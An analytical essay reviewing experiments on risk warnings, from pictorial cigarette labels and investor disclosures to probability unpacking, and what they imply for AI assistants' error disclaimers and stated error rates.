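Pictures caught people's attention, upset them and made them think about the warning, but had almost no effect on how likely they thought harm was. The estimate for perceived likelihood is also one of the most precise, drawn from 16 samples with 20,772 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.07, well below the conventional threshold for a small effect. The much larger effect on thinking about the warning comes from only five samples in the 2020 analysis, with an interval from 0.30 to 2.24.

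This is a serious problem for the format-distance hypothesis. If a concrete format made harm seem likelier, a photograph of a diseased lung should do so. The 2020 analysis also covered experiential risk, which researchers measured with questions such as how easy it is to imagine having lung cancer. These questions are the closest the studies come to measuring whether the disease feels near. The effect was 0.06 and not statistically significant, although only about 1,000 people answered such questions. The effect on perceived severity wasn't significant either, and the three samples that measured it gave inconsistent results.

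Only one experiment in the 2015 analysis measured behaviour. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, then ran a four-week randomised trial in California and North Carolina, putting pictorial or text-only warnings on smokers' own packs. According to Noar and colleagues, the trial had 2,149 participants, and those with pictorial warnings were more likely to report trying to quit and to have stayed off cigarettes at the end. Yet the pictures did not raise their beliefs about the risk any more than text did, so measuring only perceived risk would have missed the warnings' effect on behaviour.

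Noar and colleagues consider several reasons why perceived likelihood didn't move. Smokers might already have rated the risk as high as the scale allowed, although average ratings in the studies left room for an increase. The warnings also give no figures, only statements that smoking causes a disease. Opposing reactions may have cancelled out. In one experiment, people who felt more fear and disgust thought the risk was higher, while people who felt angrier at the warning thought it was lower. Pictures and text may also raise perceived likelihood by the same amount, which a comparison between the two would miss, but Noar and colleagues note that studies of countries introducing pictorial warnings have found little sign of such a rise.

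They conclude that the pictures probably change behaviour by provoking emotion. The image still has to fit the message, because in one study upsetting pictures unrelated to smoking worked worse than relevant ones. The emotional effect doesn't seem to come from differences in wording, since it was about the same whether the two warnings used identical text (0.58) or different text (0.61).

Whether picture warnings would work for AI advice depends first on the behaviour they are meant to change. Every cigarette is harmful, so a smoker makes a good decision each time fear leads them to skip one. If fear leads users to ignore a mostly accurate AI assistant, they will mostly be ignoring good answers. A warning would need to make users more afraid when they ask about warfarin but not when they ask for a recipe, and the tobacco experiments don't test whether a picture can do that.

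A picture shown once, when someone opens an account, would be a much weaker warning than one on a cigarette pack, which a pack-a-day smoker may see 7,300 times a year, often just before lighting a cigarette. Repetition might also dull the reaction. Outside the United States, pictures had a larger emotional effect in countries that didn't yet require them (0.97) than in countries that did (0.61). But the United States had no pictorial warnings and showed the smallest effect (0.48), so novelty can't be the whole explanation.

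A picture or example showing that an AI assistant can miss a dangerous drug interaction might change users' beliefs more than a photograph of a lung changes smokers' beliefs. Some users may have no idea that this can happen, while nearly all smokers have heard that smoking causes lung cancer.

### Specific and boilerplate disclosures to investors

Photographs of tumours add emotion as well as detail. Company reports test the effect of detail with less emotion, because listed companies have to describe the risks they face and can do so in specific or general terms. In 2009, Yahoo named Google, Microsoft, AOL and Facebook as its main competitors, while Google's report that year referred only to categories such as general-purpose search engines and social networking sites. Regulators in Britain and the United States have complained for years about such general descriptions, known as boilerplate.

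Arikan (2021), in *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors' judgments*, tested whether the regulators were right to worry. Arikan recruited 200 people online and analyzed data from 170 of them. Participants read about HiddenEscapes, an invented online travel company, and then read one of two versions of its statement about competition.

The boilerplate version said the company competed with other online travel agencies, and with traditional ones that could reach "certain customers" more easily. The specific version named two rivals, FarEscapes and ExclusiveEscapes, and said the customers were elderly. It also said a competitor had started advertising on television, instead of mentioning only that competitors were improving their brand recognition. Both versions said competition was likely to hurt the company and would considerably reduce its revenues.

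Some participants had first read a magazine extract about fierce competition among online travel agents. After reading the disclosure, all participants rated how likely they were to invest, how risky the company was and how credible its managers were. They then read a news story in which the risk had come true. HiddenEscapes had lost a large share of its market, and its revenues and share price had fallen. Participants said how surprised they were and rated the investment and the managers again.

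Before the bad news, people who read the specific version were less willing to invest than people who read the boilerplate, but only if they had also read the magazine extract. Without it, the wording made no significant difference. After the bad news, readers of the boilerplate were more surprised, found the managers less credible and revised their judgments more than readers of the specific version did.

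If anything, the boilerplate covered more threats than the specific version, since "certain customers" could include business travellers as well as the elderly. Arikan compares this to an experiment on flight insurance, in which people were willing to pay more for cover against death by terrorism than for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

Arikan offers two explanations. Specific details are more vivid, so the threat comes to mind more easily. Investors may also infer that managers who name a rival are worried about it. This second explanation doesn't depend on concrete thinking, and the inference may be sensible. Users of an assistant could likewise suspect that a company that publishes the warfarin story has received many similar complaints.

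Specific wording may have influenced the people who read the magazine extract because they were reading carefully, rather than because they already knew about the risk. Arikan asked them what the extract was about and excluded the 25 who didn't mention competition. Only people who had seen the extract could fail this check, so the exclusions left a more attentive group in that half of the experiment.

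An AI warning equivalent to the specific disclosure would describe a failure rather than tell a story about one user. The disclosure is about the one company an investor is judging, but an AI user judges hundreds of answers, and a specific warning helps only if the user can recognise which of them it covers. Participants risked none of their own money, so the experiment measured stated intentions rather than actual investment decisions.

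The finding about surprise seems more useful. It suggests that a user who has seen only "AI can make mistakes" might be more shocked by a bad answer, and lose more trust, than one who had read that the assistant misses drug interactions. The user would have to discover the mistake, though. Arikan's investors read about the problem in a news story, but a patient with a bleeding stomach may never connect the bleeding to the assistant's answer. The investors also rated the credibility of the managers who wrote the disclosure. The developer is the counterpart of those managers, so users might lose trust in the company and its future warnings.

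### Flea bites and the parts of a risk

More detail can also make a risk seem smaller. In Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), *The Unlikelihood Effect*, 390 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a newly discovered infection. Three groups then each got different details and rated how likely people were to catch the infection. They answered on a slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100 without showing any numbers.

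| Details shown after the 58% figure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One type of flea, responsible for the whole 58% | 56.2 |
| Seven types of flea, without separate probabilities | 61.1 |
| Seven types of flea, each with its own probability | 47.9 |

All three groups read the same total. Naming seven fleas raised the rating by about 5 points, but adding a probability to each name lowered it by 13 points, to well below the rating for a single flea.

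The rise fits an older idea called support theory, which holds that an event seems likelier when people see a list of the ways it can happen, because each item reminds them that it could. But Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that breaking an event into its possible forms can also make it seem less likely, especially when people could easily have thought of those forms themselves. The extra detail makes the event harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that it is improbable. A warning that lists wrong doses, missed interactions and outdated guidelines could therefore raise or lower users' estimates of how likely an error is.

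The fall has a different cause. Karmarkar and Kupor propose that small probabilities make people think of reasons why the event might not happen. The arithmetic suggests a simpler mistake. Seven types of flea share a total of 58%, so each causes the infection in about 8 people out of 100:

58% ÷ 7 ≈ 8.3%

These are different people, so the correct total is the sum of the figures, 58 infected people out of 100. Averaging them gives 8.3%, about a seventh of the true risk. Someone who remembers only that the numbers were "around eight" makes the same error without calculating anything.

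Not many people need to make it. Suppose that a share q of the third group answers 8.3 and that everyone else answers 56.2, like the people who read about one flea. The group's average will match the observed 47.9 if

56.2 − q × (56.2 − 8.3) = 47.9

which gives q ≈ 0.17. One person in six could produce the entire drop while the other five were unaffected.

When other researchers re-examined the data and repeated the experiment, most people who saw the separate probabilities still answered near 58, while a small group answered far lower. The researchers then tried two ways of helping people understand the figures. The effect was much smaller when a pie chart showed the seven probabilities (d = 0.23) than in a repeat without the chart (d = 0.70). It disappeared when people first solved a similar addition problem about car ownership. In other scenarios these aids shrank the effect without removing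 it, so misread numbers explain much of the effect but perhaps not all of it.

Karmarkar and Kupor's other experiments rule out some alternative explanations. One group read that a medicine for constipation gives 70% of people a headache. Another read that it gives 70% of people a headache through one protein and a further 0.001% through a second. The second group read about a slightly higher risk but rated it lower, at 6.9 out of 10 compared with 7.5, and found the information just as credible. In an experiment on turmeric, ratings fell whether the spice was said to harm the immune system or to boost it, so wishful thinking can't explain the result. They also report that the effect influenced how people looked for information and what they decided, as well as their ratings.

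Specific details in official health information can also affect how people perceive a risk. Medical Xpress' *The more specifics people have on potential dangers* (2022) gives the example of a gene variant that can lead to Alzheimer's disease. About 27% of people carry it, but the risk seems less pressing when readers learn that 25% have one copy and 2% have two.

A developer could easily make this mistake with an error-rate statement. Suppose a warning divides the 4% of medication answers that are wrong into five kinds of error, each making up 0.8% of all answers. In the earlier example, checking a medication answer is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1%. A user who adds the figures gets 4% and checks, but the added detail could lead another user to take the risk to be 0.8% and wrongly skip the check.

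The effect might be weaker at such low rates. The flea experiment split a total of 58%, which turned a probable event into a series of improbable ones. An error rate of 4% already looks small, so splitting it changes the impression less.

A second difference could make the component figures more misleading for AI users. Karmarkar and Kupor told participants that the fleas lived in every part of the world, so each person faced all seven risks at once. Someone who asks an assistant a question faces only the errors that question can produce. If a tenth of medication questions are about drug interactions, then missed interactions in 0.8% of all answers amount to errors in 8% of the answers about interactions:

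0.8% ÷ 10% = 8%

The error rate that matters to the patient on warfarin is therefore ten times the figure on the screen and twice the overall error rate. To be useful, a breakdown would have to give the error rate for each type of question rather than divide the overall rate among the types.

### Stories with a victim

One experiment compared stories with statistics as ways of describing harms caused by AI. The researchers used ChatGPT to draft short texts about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, then edited them for consistency. Each text had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

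Every text raised concern, but the stories about a victim raised it significantly more. Participants found those stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis linked the extra concern to this vividness. However, the researchers varied whether a text had a victim, not how vivid it was, so the extra concern could have come from something that accompanied vividness, such as sympathy for the victim. The most persuasive story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one that hadn't come from a news report.

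This result supports only limited conclusions because the experiment measured concern about AI in general, not estimates of how often harm occurs or decisions about whether to follow advice. People can become more concerned about deepfakes without feeling more likely to be the victim of one. The statistics also described how widespread a harm was, whereas an error rate describes how often one assistant gives wrong answers.

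A single story, even a true one, doesn't show how often an assistant makes errors. If two assistants each answer a million medication questions, one that is wrong 4% of the time makes 40,000 errors, and one that is wrong once in 10,000 answers makes 100. Both developers could probably find a patient in their records who ended up in hospital, so readers could see the same story about either assistant.

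Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this exact. A reader who is unsure which assistant they are using should multiply the odds that it is the bad one by

P(story if the error rate is 4%) ÷ P(story if the error rate is 0.01%)

If both developers were almost certain to find such a case, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds shouldn't change. If the developer had instead picked one answer at random and it had turned out to be wrong, the ratio would be 4% ÷ 0.01%, or 400, and the reader would have strong evidence that the assistant was unreliable. The strength of the evidence depends on how the developer chose the example, which developers rarely explain in their warnings.

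One story about an AI error gives a reader good reason to raise their estimate of the error rate in two cases. The first is when the reader thought that such an error could never happen. The second is when developers tend to publish such stories only if the problem is common, because the decision to publish is then evidence, as it may have been for Arikan's investors. Otherwise, raising the estimate is a mistake, even if the new estimate happens to be closer to the truth. The story can still properly change the reader's view of how much harm an error does.

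Stories can also make an issue feel closer without changing what people think should be done about it. In the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues described earlier, some participants read a ready-made story by an expert, and others used the AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Subtracting one reported effect from another gives a rough comparison between these two groups. The ready-made stories made the issue feel closer by about 0.44 standard deviations for science funding and 0.52 for satellite security, while their effects on support for action were about −0.06 and 0.13.

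Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that the personalised stories had more influence on people who knew little about the subject. For science funding, the gain in closeness over the ready-made story was 0.55 standard deviations among people with little familiarity and about 0.16 among the rest. In Arikan's study, by contrast, specific wording mattered only to people who had just read about the risk. These results could both hold if a short reminder helps people make sense of a detail, while long familiarity leaves them with less to learn. Together, they make it hard to predict whether an example-based warning would have more effect on new users or on experienced ones.

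The AI-harm result is also harder to apply to advice if the victim doesn't resemble the reader. The target of a deepfake didn't ask an AI for anything and could hardly have avoided the harm by checking an answer. The patient in the warfarin story did ask, and could have called a pharmacist. A reader in the patient's position can learn something about what to do from that story, but not from one about a deepfake.

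## The one-line disclaimer in today's AI assistants

In March 2025, ChatGPT displayed a line of small print that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Always check important information", according to the dissertation *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025). The line included no story about a victim and no percentage. *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (Willison, 2023) quotes an earlier warning that appeared on every page of the interface: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The newer line added advice but dropped the rough indication of what might be wrong.

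The companies give more detail on their help pages. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may sound highly confident when it is wrong, and advises people to treat its output as a first draft and to verify quotes, data and technical information. On its help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, Anthropic tells users not to rely on Claude as their only source and to scrutinise any high-stakes advice. It also mentions quotes that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. Neither page gives an error rate or an example of a specific wrong answer and its consequences.

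The closest OpenAI comes to a failure description is in a document for parents. *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* says that made-up answers are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are very complex or specific, or when the answer depends on recent information. Users are unlikely to have that guide open when they ask ChatGPT a question. It might not help the patient on warfarin anyway, because "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" is a short, clear question that doesn't depend on recent information.

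The advice to check "important information" leaves users to decide what is important. Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, and the one-line disclaimer includes neither. A patient on warfarin who thinks ibuprofen is harmless won't see a question about taking it as important, yet needs the warning more than a patient who already knows that mixing painkillers with warfarin is dangerous.

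### Medical students and ambiguous diagnoses

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested nearly the same wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases, each written to make two diagnoses plausible, and chose one diagnosis per case. Students then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the diagnosis they had rejected was correct, and they could change their answer. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

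Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it. If the groups were the same size, that is about 43 changes without the warning and 44 with it, out of roughly 280 decisions in each group.

These data are too imprecise to support the title's claim that the warnings "fail". Because there were so few changes to compare, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. The warning could have halved the odds of following ChatGPT, or more than doubled them, without the trial detecting it.

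The students also gave little weight to ChatGPT's advice. Their average weight of advice, a measure that runs from 0 when people ignore advice to 1 when they adopt it completely, was 0.15, compared with about 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it. Patients without medical training might trust ChatGPT much more at first, so a warning could have a larger effect on them.

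Because both diagnoses were plausible, neither switching to ChatGPT's diagnosis nor refusing to switch was clearly a mistake, so the trial can't show whether the warning made reliance more appropriate. However, among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059). If that difference is real, it suggests that the warning led some students to examine the advice more closely without changing what they decided, an effect that measuring reliance alone would have missed.

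### Law-school questions and jars of beans

A better test needs advice that is clearly right or wrong and people inclined to follow it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 Americans online for an experiment with both. Participants answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. They could earn a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was bad.

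Everyone received the same advice in one of four forms. One group saw it unaltered. Another saw it with a disclaimer at the end, which said that the assistant might lack information about their context and that they should verify the advice and adapt it to their problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model was uncertain about. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

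The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when their own first answer differed. Bo and colleagues divide the first percentage by the second. A ratio of 1 would mean people followed wrong advice as often as right advice.

| Form of the advice | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
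| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the one-sentence disclaimer improved the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). The other two changes, which were more elaborate, also made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but apparently made them more likely to reject right advice. Of all these experiments, this one has the most encouraging result for one-line disclaimers.

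But this result, at p = 0.04, could easily be due to chance, because Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with its value under unaltered advice 12 times, across three interventions, two tasks and several definitions of reliance. It is also hard to see how the sentence could have worked. It was the same under right and wrong answers, so it didn't help people tell which to reject. It could have prompted them to examine the reasoning more carefully, but it added the least time of the three interventions.

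The disclaimer didn't improve the ratio significantly for the jars. If following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it, people followed good advice 80% of the time without the disclaimer and 74% with it. For bad advice, the figures were 61% and 53%. None of these differences was significant, but they show how much a disclaimer's value depends on the accuracy of the AI. Suppose that the differences are real and that people disagree with 100 pieces of advice. If half of the advice is bad, the disclaimer prevents them from following 4 bad pieces and 3 good ones. If only 4 of the 100 are bad, and people react in the same way, it prevents

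- 4 × (61% − 53%) ≈ 0.3 cases of following bad advice
- 96 × (80% − 74%) ≈ 5.8 cases of following good advice

People would then lose 18 good pieces of advice for each bad one they avoided. This tradeoff gets worse as assistants become more accurate, unless the warning helps people tell good advice from bad.

Participants also rated the advice at the end of the experiment. Those who had seen the disclaimer rated the advice as less helpful, but not significantly less accurate, than those who had seen the unaltered version did. The disclaimer may therefore have changed what people did on the LSAT questions without changing how likely they thought the AI was to be wrong.

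This disclaimer also differed slightly from the one ChatGPT's users see. It came at the end of every answer rather than at the edge of the screen, and it gave a reason for checking. That reason may be a good one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a trial of AI medical assistants in which the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Something evidently went wrong in the conversations. A patient on warfarin who asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain, without mentioning the warfarin, may get an answer that would be reasonable only for someone not taking it. A reminder that the assistant may not know the user's circumstances could alert people to that problem, whereas "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't.

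However, participants were asked not to consult other sources, so they could respond to a disclaimer only by thinking again. The experiment therefore can't show whether a disclaimer leads people to call a pharmacist.

### Longer texts about AI's strengths and limitations

If one line is too short to have much effect, a paragraph might do better. Henestrosa's dissertation includes three experiments on this, which she ran with Joachim Kimmerle and which also appeared separately as *Always Check Important Information!* (2025). Participants read a short introduction to AI that writes text, then an article they believed an AI had written, alone or with a human. The basic introduction only described the technology, while other versions added its strengths, its limitations or both. Despite the paper's title, none of the versions was ChatGPT's footnote. Participants then rated the credibility of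 the article and its source.

| Participants | Subject of the article | Source credibility after reading about limitations |
|---|---|---|
| 341 German speakers, 2021 | Climate change | Not significantly different from reading about strengths |
| 409 Americans, 2022 | Fat-shaming | Lower than after the basic text, but only if the AI was the sole author |
| 512 German speakers, 2024 | Social media and mental health | Higher than the average for the other introductions |

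The introductions had no clear effect on the credibility of the articles themselves. In the first experiment, readers who had learned about the AI's limitations found the articles about as credible as readers who had learned about its strengths did. Replacing emotional words such as "terrifying" with neutral ones raised credibility by almost one point on a seven-point scale. People seem to have judged the text mainly by how it was written. That is a problem for any general warning, because AI assistants write fluently whether or not they are right.

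The 2024 experiment also included a group that saw no introduction, and its ratings didn't differ from those of people who saw the basic one. We can infer little from this about the usual disclaimer, since the basic text described the technology without warning about errors. The text on limitations is closer to that disclaimer, and it didn't lower credibility even though it was longer and more specific than ChatGPT's footnote.

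These ratings measure something close to trust, not perceived risk or reliance. Participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose if the article was wrong. A reader who rates a social media article as credible might still hesitate to take a pill on an AI's advice.

### What the wider literature measured

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors while doing a task, including the experiments by Kıyak and colleagues and Bo and colleagues. They were mainly interested in assistants that answer on behalf of an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot, but found so few studies of these that they relied mostly on studies of similar settings. They concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, although they are among the easiest measures to deploy. Source links and descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

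The review separates reliance from verification and from skepticism, which it defines as recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking. Skepticism overlaps with perceived risk but leaves out how serious an error would be. Blanchard and colleagues classify all 18 studies as examining reliance, six as examining verification, and only two as examining skepticism. When a warning fails to change reliance, it is therefore usually impossible to tell why. People may not have noticed it, may have noticed it but still thought an error unlikely, or may have expected errors but decided that checking was too much trouble.

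In one study in the review, Spearing and colleagues taught people to be wary of AI as a source before showing them misinformation written by AI. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the false claims. A company that measured only trust would have concluded that the intervention worked.

The review by Blanchard and colleagues is more negative about disclaimers than one of its sources, the experiment by Bo and colleagues. It cites that experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but the experiment didn't measure awareness of the warning, and its disclaimer did change behaviour on the LSAT questions. "Weak and mixed" is a fair summary of the evidence, but "no effect" would go too far, especially as the clearest null result comes from students who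 mostly ignored the AI.

### Three reasons for a weak effect

The simplest reason is that a permanent notice like ChatGPT's appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change the odds that a particular answer is wrong. People can still learn from it that AI assistants make errors, but only once, and only if they don't already know. Henestrosa cites an earlier survey of the German public in which 56% knew that statements by a text-writing AI can be incorrect. That majority had little to learn from the notice, though it would have been news to some of the others.

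Researchers more often mention habituation, the tendency to stop noticing things seen repeatedly. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect this way, and suggest that it may work best for new users or in occasional, short interactions. They propose varying it within the conversation or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

Todkar (2026) looked for signs of habituation to disclaimers in *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory study of 378 ratings by 52 people. Participants read short passages about finance, medicine or AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

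| Placement | Average reported influence |
|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 3.12 |
| Small type at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold type at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

The differences weren't statistically significant. For the passages on AI, the banner scored 3.11 and the version without a disclaimer 3.12. Todkar interprets this as a sign that people accustomed to AI products no longer notice banners. But people reported moderate influence from a warning even when there wasn't one, so their answers don't reliably measure how much a real one affected them. Todkar also didn't measure whether anyone noticed the banner, or whether people paid less attention to it over time.

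Henestrosa and Kimmerle's experiments provide better evidence on attention. In the last one, participants had to identify which two of four statements came from the introduction they had just read. Of the 665 people who had passed the earlier checks, 154 (23%) failed. The rate among those who read an introduction was higher, because the 665 include people who were shown none and so had nothing to recall. Everyone was reading the text for the first time, so the failures came from ordinary inattention rather than habituation. People presumably pay even less attention to a footnote they don't have to read.

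But getting people's attention may not be enough. Henestrosa and Kimmerle excluded everyone who failed the recall test, and even the remaining participants, who remembered what they had read, didn't find the article less credible after reading about the AI's limitations. Habituation can't explain that, though it might explain why the medical students ignored a line that many of them had probably seen in ChatGPT before. None of these experiments varied how often people had already seen a notice or followed the same users for weeks, so none tested habituation properly.

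The remaining explanation is that people take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One of Todkar's participants said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. Evidence for it would be that people trusted the same passages more with a disclaimer than without, but Todkar reports trust by subject and by whether the passage used persuasive language, not by disclaimer. Comments from a few participants show that some people react this way, but not how common the reaction is.

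Henestrosa and Kimmerle's 2024 experiment comes closer to testing the honesty explanation. People who had read about the AI's limitations rated the source's credibility 0.28 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than the average for the other introductions. Henestrosa and Kimmerle mention an older experiment in which people who learned why a system might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have. However, reading about the AI's strengths also raised source credibility, by 0.38 points, so people may simply trust a technology more once someone has explained it. In the 2022 experiment, source credibility for articles written by an AI alone was lower after the text on limitations (5.51) than after the basic text (6.32). The honesty explanation is therefore plausible for some readers but has little consistent support.

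Designers would need to know which explanation is right, because the remedies conflict. If people no longer notice the line, larger type or a less predictable position could help. If they notice it and find it reassuring, making it more prominent could increase their trust in bad answers. If it lacks information, changing its size or position would do little, and the company would have to say something more specific.

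### Why organisations keep the format

A one-line disclaimer is easy to add because it fits every answer and the company doesn't have to measure or publish an error rate to write it. It may also offer some legal protection, since Henestrosa points out that website operators can use disclaimers to exclude liability.

The protection depends partly on who the user is. Willison discusses an American lawyer who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Many people argued that the lawyer should have read the warning, which was on every page, but Willison thought the warning was clearly inadequate. Courts in several countries have since penalised lawyers for similar filings, and Blanchard and colleagues report that judges treated these as failures to verify, not as excusable errors by a tool. A public database listed 1,434 such cases by May 2026. Warnings therefore don't prevent all such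 errors, but we can't tell how many they do prevent, because nobody knows how often lawyers caught an invented case in time.

An organisation whose own chatbot misinforms a customer is in a weaker position. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The arguments they describe didn't depend on a disclaimer, so the decision doesn't settle whether "this chatbot can make mistakes" would have protected the airline. It does suggest that an organisation can't count on customers to check one part of its website against another. A company that provides a general assistant and doesn't speak for an airline or a hospital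 might be treated differently.

A disclaimer also doesn't entitle a company to exaggerate elsewhere. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. One company, DoNotPay, had to pay $193,000 for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Blanchard and colleagues argue that advertising a tool as reliable can suppress the doubts that the disclaimer is supposed to raise. For example, a promise of "answers you can trust" on a health assistant's home page could weaken the disclaimer in small print below it.

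Laws on AI transparency don't necessarily require a warning about errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to tell users that AI is involved and to make AI-generated content identifiable. A chatbot could tell the patient on warfarin that it is an AI, as Article 50 requires, without mentioning that it sometimes gets drug interactions wrong.

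## Telling users the AI's error percentage

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether telling people an AI's error rate affects how they respond to its wrong advice. Their simulated AI made the same mistake every time, so they could also check whether people kept making that mistake after the AI was removed.

### An invented disease and a biased AI

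In the first of their three experiments, 175 Spanish-speaking university students with an average age of 18.5 imagined that they were clinicians looking for an invented disease in images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, in ratios from 80/20 to 20/80. Some students learned that a majority of dark cells meant the patient had the disease, and others learned the reverse. All the students had to pass a practice round, so they could do the task without help.

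Everyone then read that an AI system would offer recommendations. One group also read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", and another read that 80% were correct. The third group read no figure.

The students classified 60 samples, each with the AI's verdict, "positive" or "negative", above it. The AI was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Its error rate was therefore 16.7%, which Vicente and Matute rounded to 20% in the messages. They kept the AI's errors out of the first ten images, because an early failure might have put people off the AI regardless of what they had read.

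Finally, the students learned that the AI was disconnected, and they classified 25 more samples alone. Five were 40/60 samples. Another five had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so those samples had no right answer.

| Message | People | Errors on 40/60 samples with the AI | Errors on 40/60 samples without it | Average estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 27.3% |
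| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% | 35.0% |
| No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% | 22.3% |

On average, students who read "20% wrong" followed 1.3 of the ten wrong recommendations, while those who read no figure followed 2.9. The groups did about equally well on the other samples, so the warning doesn't seem to have made people reject good advice. But the task was so easy that most people would have classified those samples correctly without the advice, so rejecting it would have barely lowered their scores.

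Telling users the AI's error percentage had no clear effect on how they classified samples without a right answer. The group given no percentage classified 54% of these samples in the direction of the AI's earlier mistake, compared with 45% and 46% in the groups given one, but the difference wasn't significant.

### Stating errors or stating accuracy

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. A good reason to expect this is that people often react differently to equivalent descriptions. Vicente and Matute cite a 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues in which people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a "50% success rate" than when they read that it had a "50% failure rate".

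Vicente and Matute's data support their conclusion only weakly. They divided the 40/60 samples into three blocks of five, two with the AI and one without. The three groups differed overall (p = 0.024). But when they compared the groups in pairs, the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second block (p = 0.022). The two groups that read a figure didn't differ significantly in any block (p = 0.997 in the second).

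Only a direct comparison can show whether "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct". The argument for error framing seems to be that "20% wrong" did significantly better than giving no figure in that block, while "80% correct" didn't (p = 0.26), but two effects of similar size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. The gap between 13% and 20% in the table corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.23, and an experiment would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

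Even the advantage over giving no figure depends on how the data are analysed. Vicente and Matute unexpectedly found that students who had learned that dark cells meant disease made more errors on the 40/60 samples than the others did. When the researchers took this into account in an analysis of the AI-assisted phase, the three groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.068).

Earlier studies disagree about whether the wording matters. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that people looking for a particular letter among others used an automated aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. In a desert survival exercise, Kim and Song (2020, 2023) compared both wordings with giving no figure. Both made people trust the AI less and accept fewer of its suggestions, and the researchers found no difference between the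 two. The new results look more like Kim and Song's, since the "80% correct" group also made fewer errors than the no-figure group, although not significantly fewer.

### What people believed and what they did

After the task, Vicente and Matute asked everyone what percentage of the AI's recommendations had been wrong. The group given no figure had the most accurate average answer, 22.3%, yet followed more of the wrong recommendations than any other group. The "80% correct" group gave the highest estimate but followed more of the wrong recommendations than the "20% wrong" group.

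The group with the highest estimate of the risk did not make the fewest errors. This suggests that how careful a warning makes people does not depend only on how much it raises their estimate.

The 35% is also odd in itself, because these students had read a figure that implied an error rate of 20%. Some of them may have misread the question and reported the share of correct recommendations instead. Suppose that one in seven answered 80% and the rest answered like the "20% wrong" group. The average would then be

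(6/7 × 27.3%) + (1/7 × 80%) ≈ 35%

This confusion would also produce roughly the observed spread in answers, a standard deviation of around 23 points, compared with 14 in the "20% wrong" group. The data are public, so someone could check this. If this explanation is right, stating the AI's accuracy didn't make it seem worse but confused a few people about which number they were being asked for.

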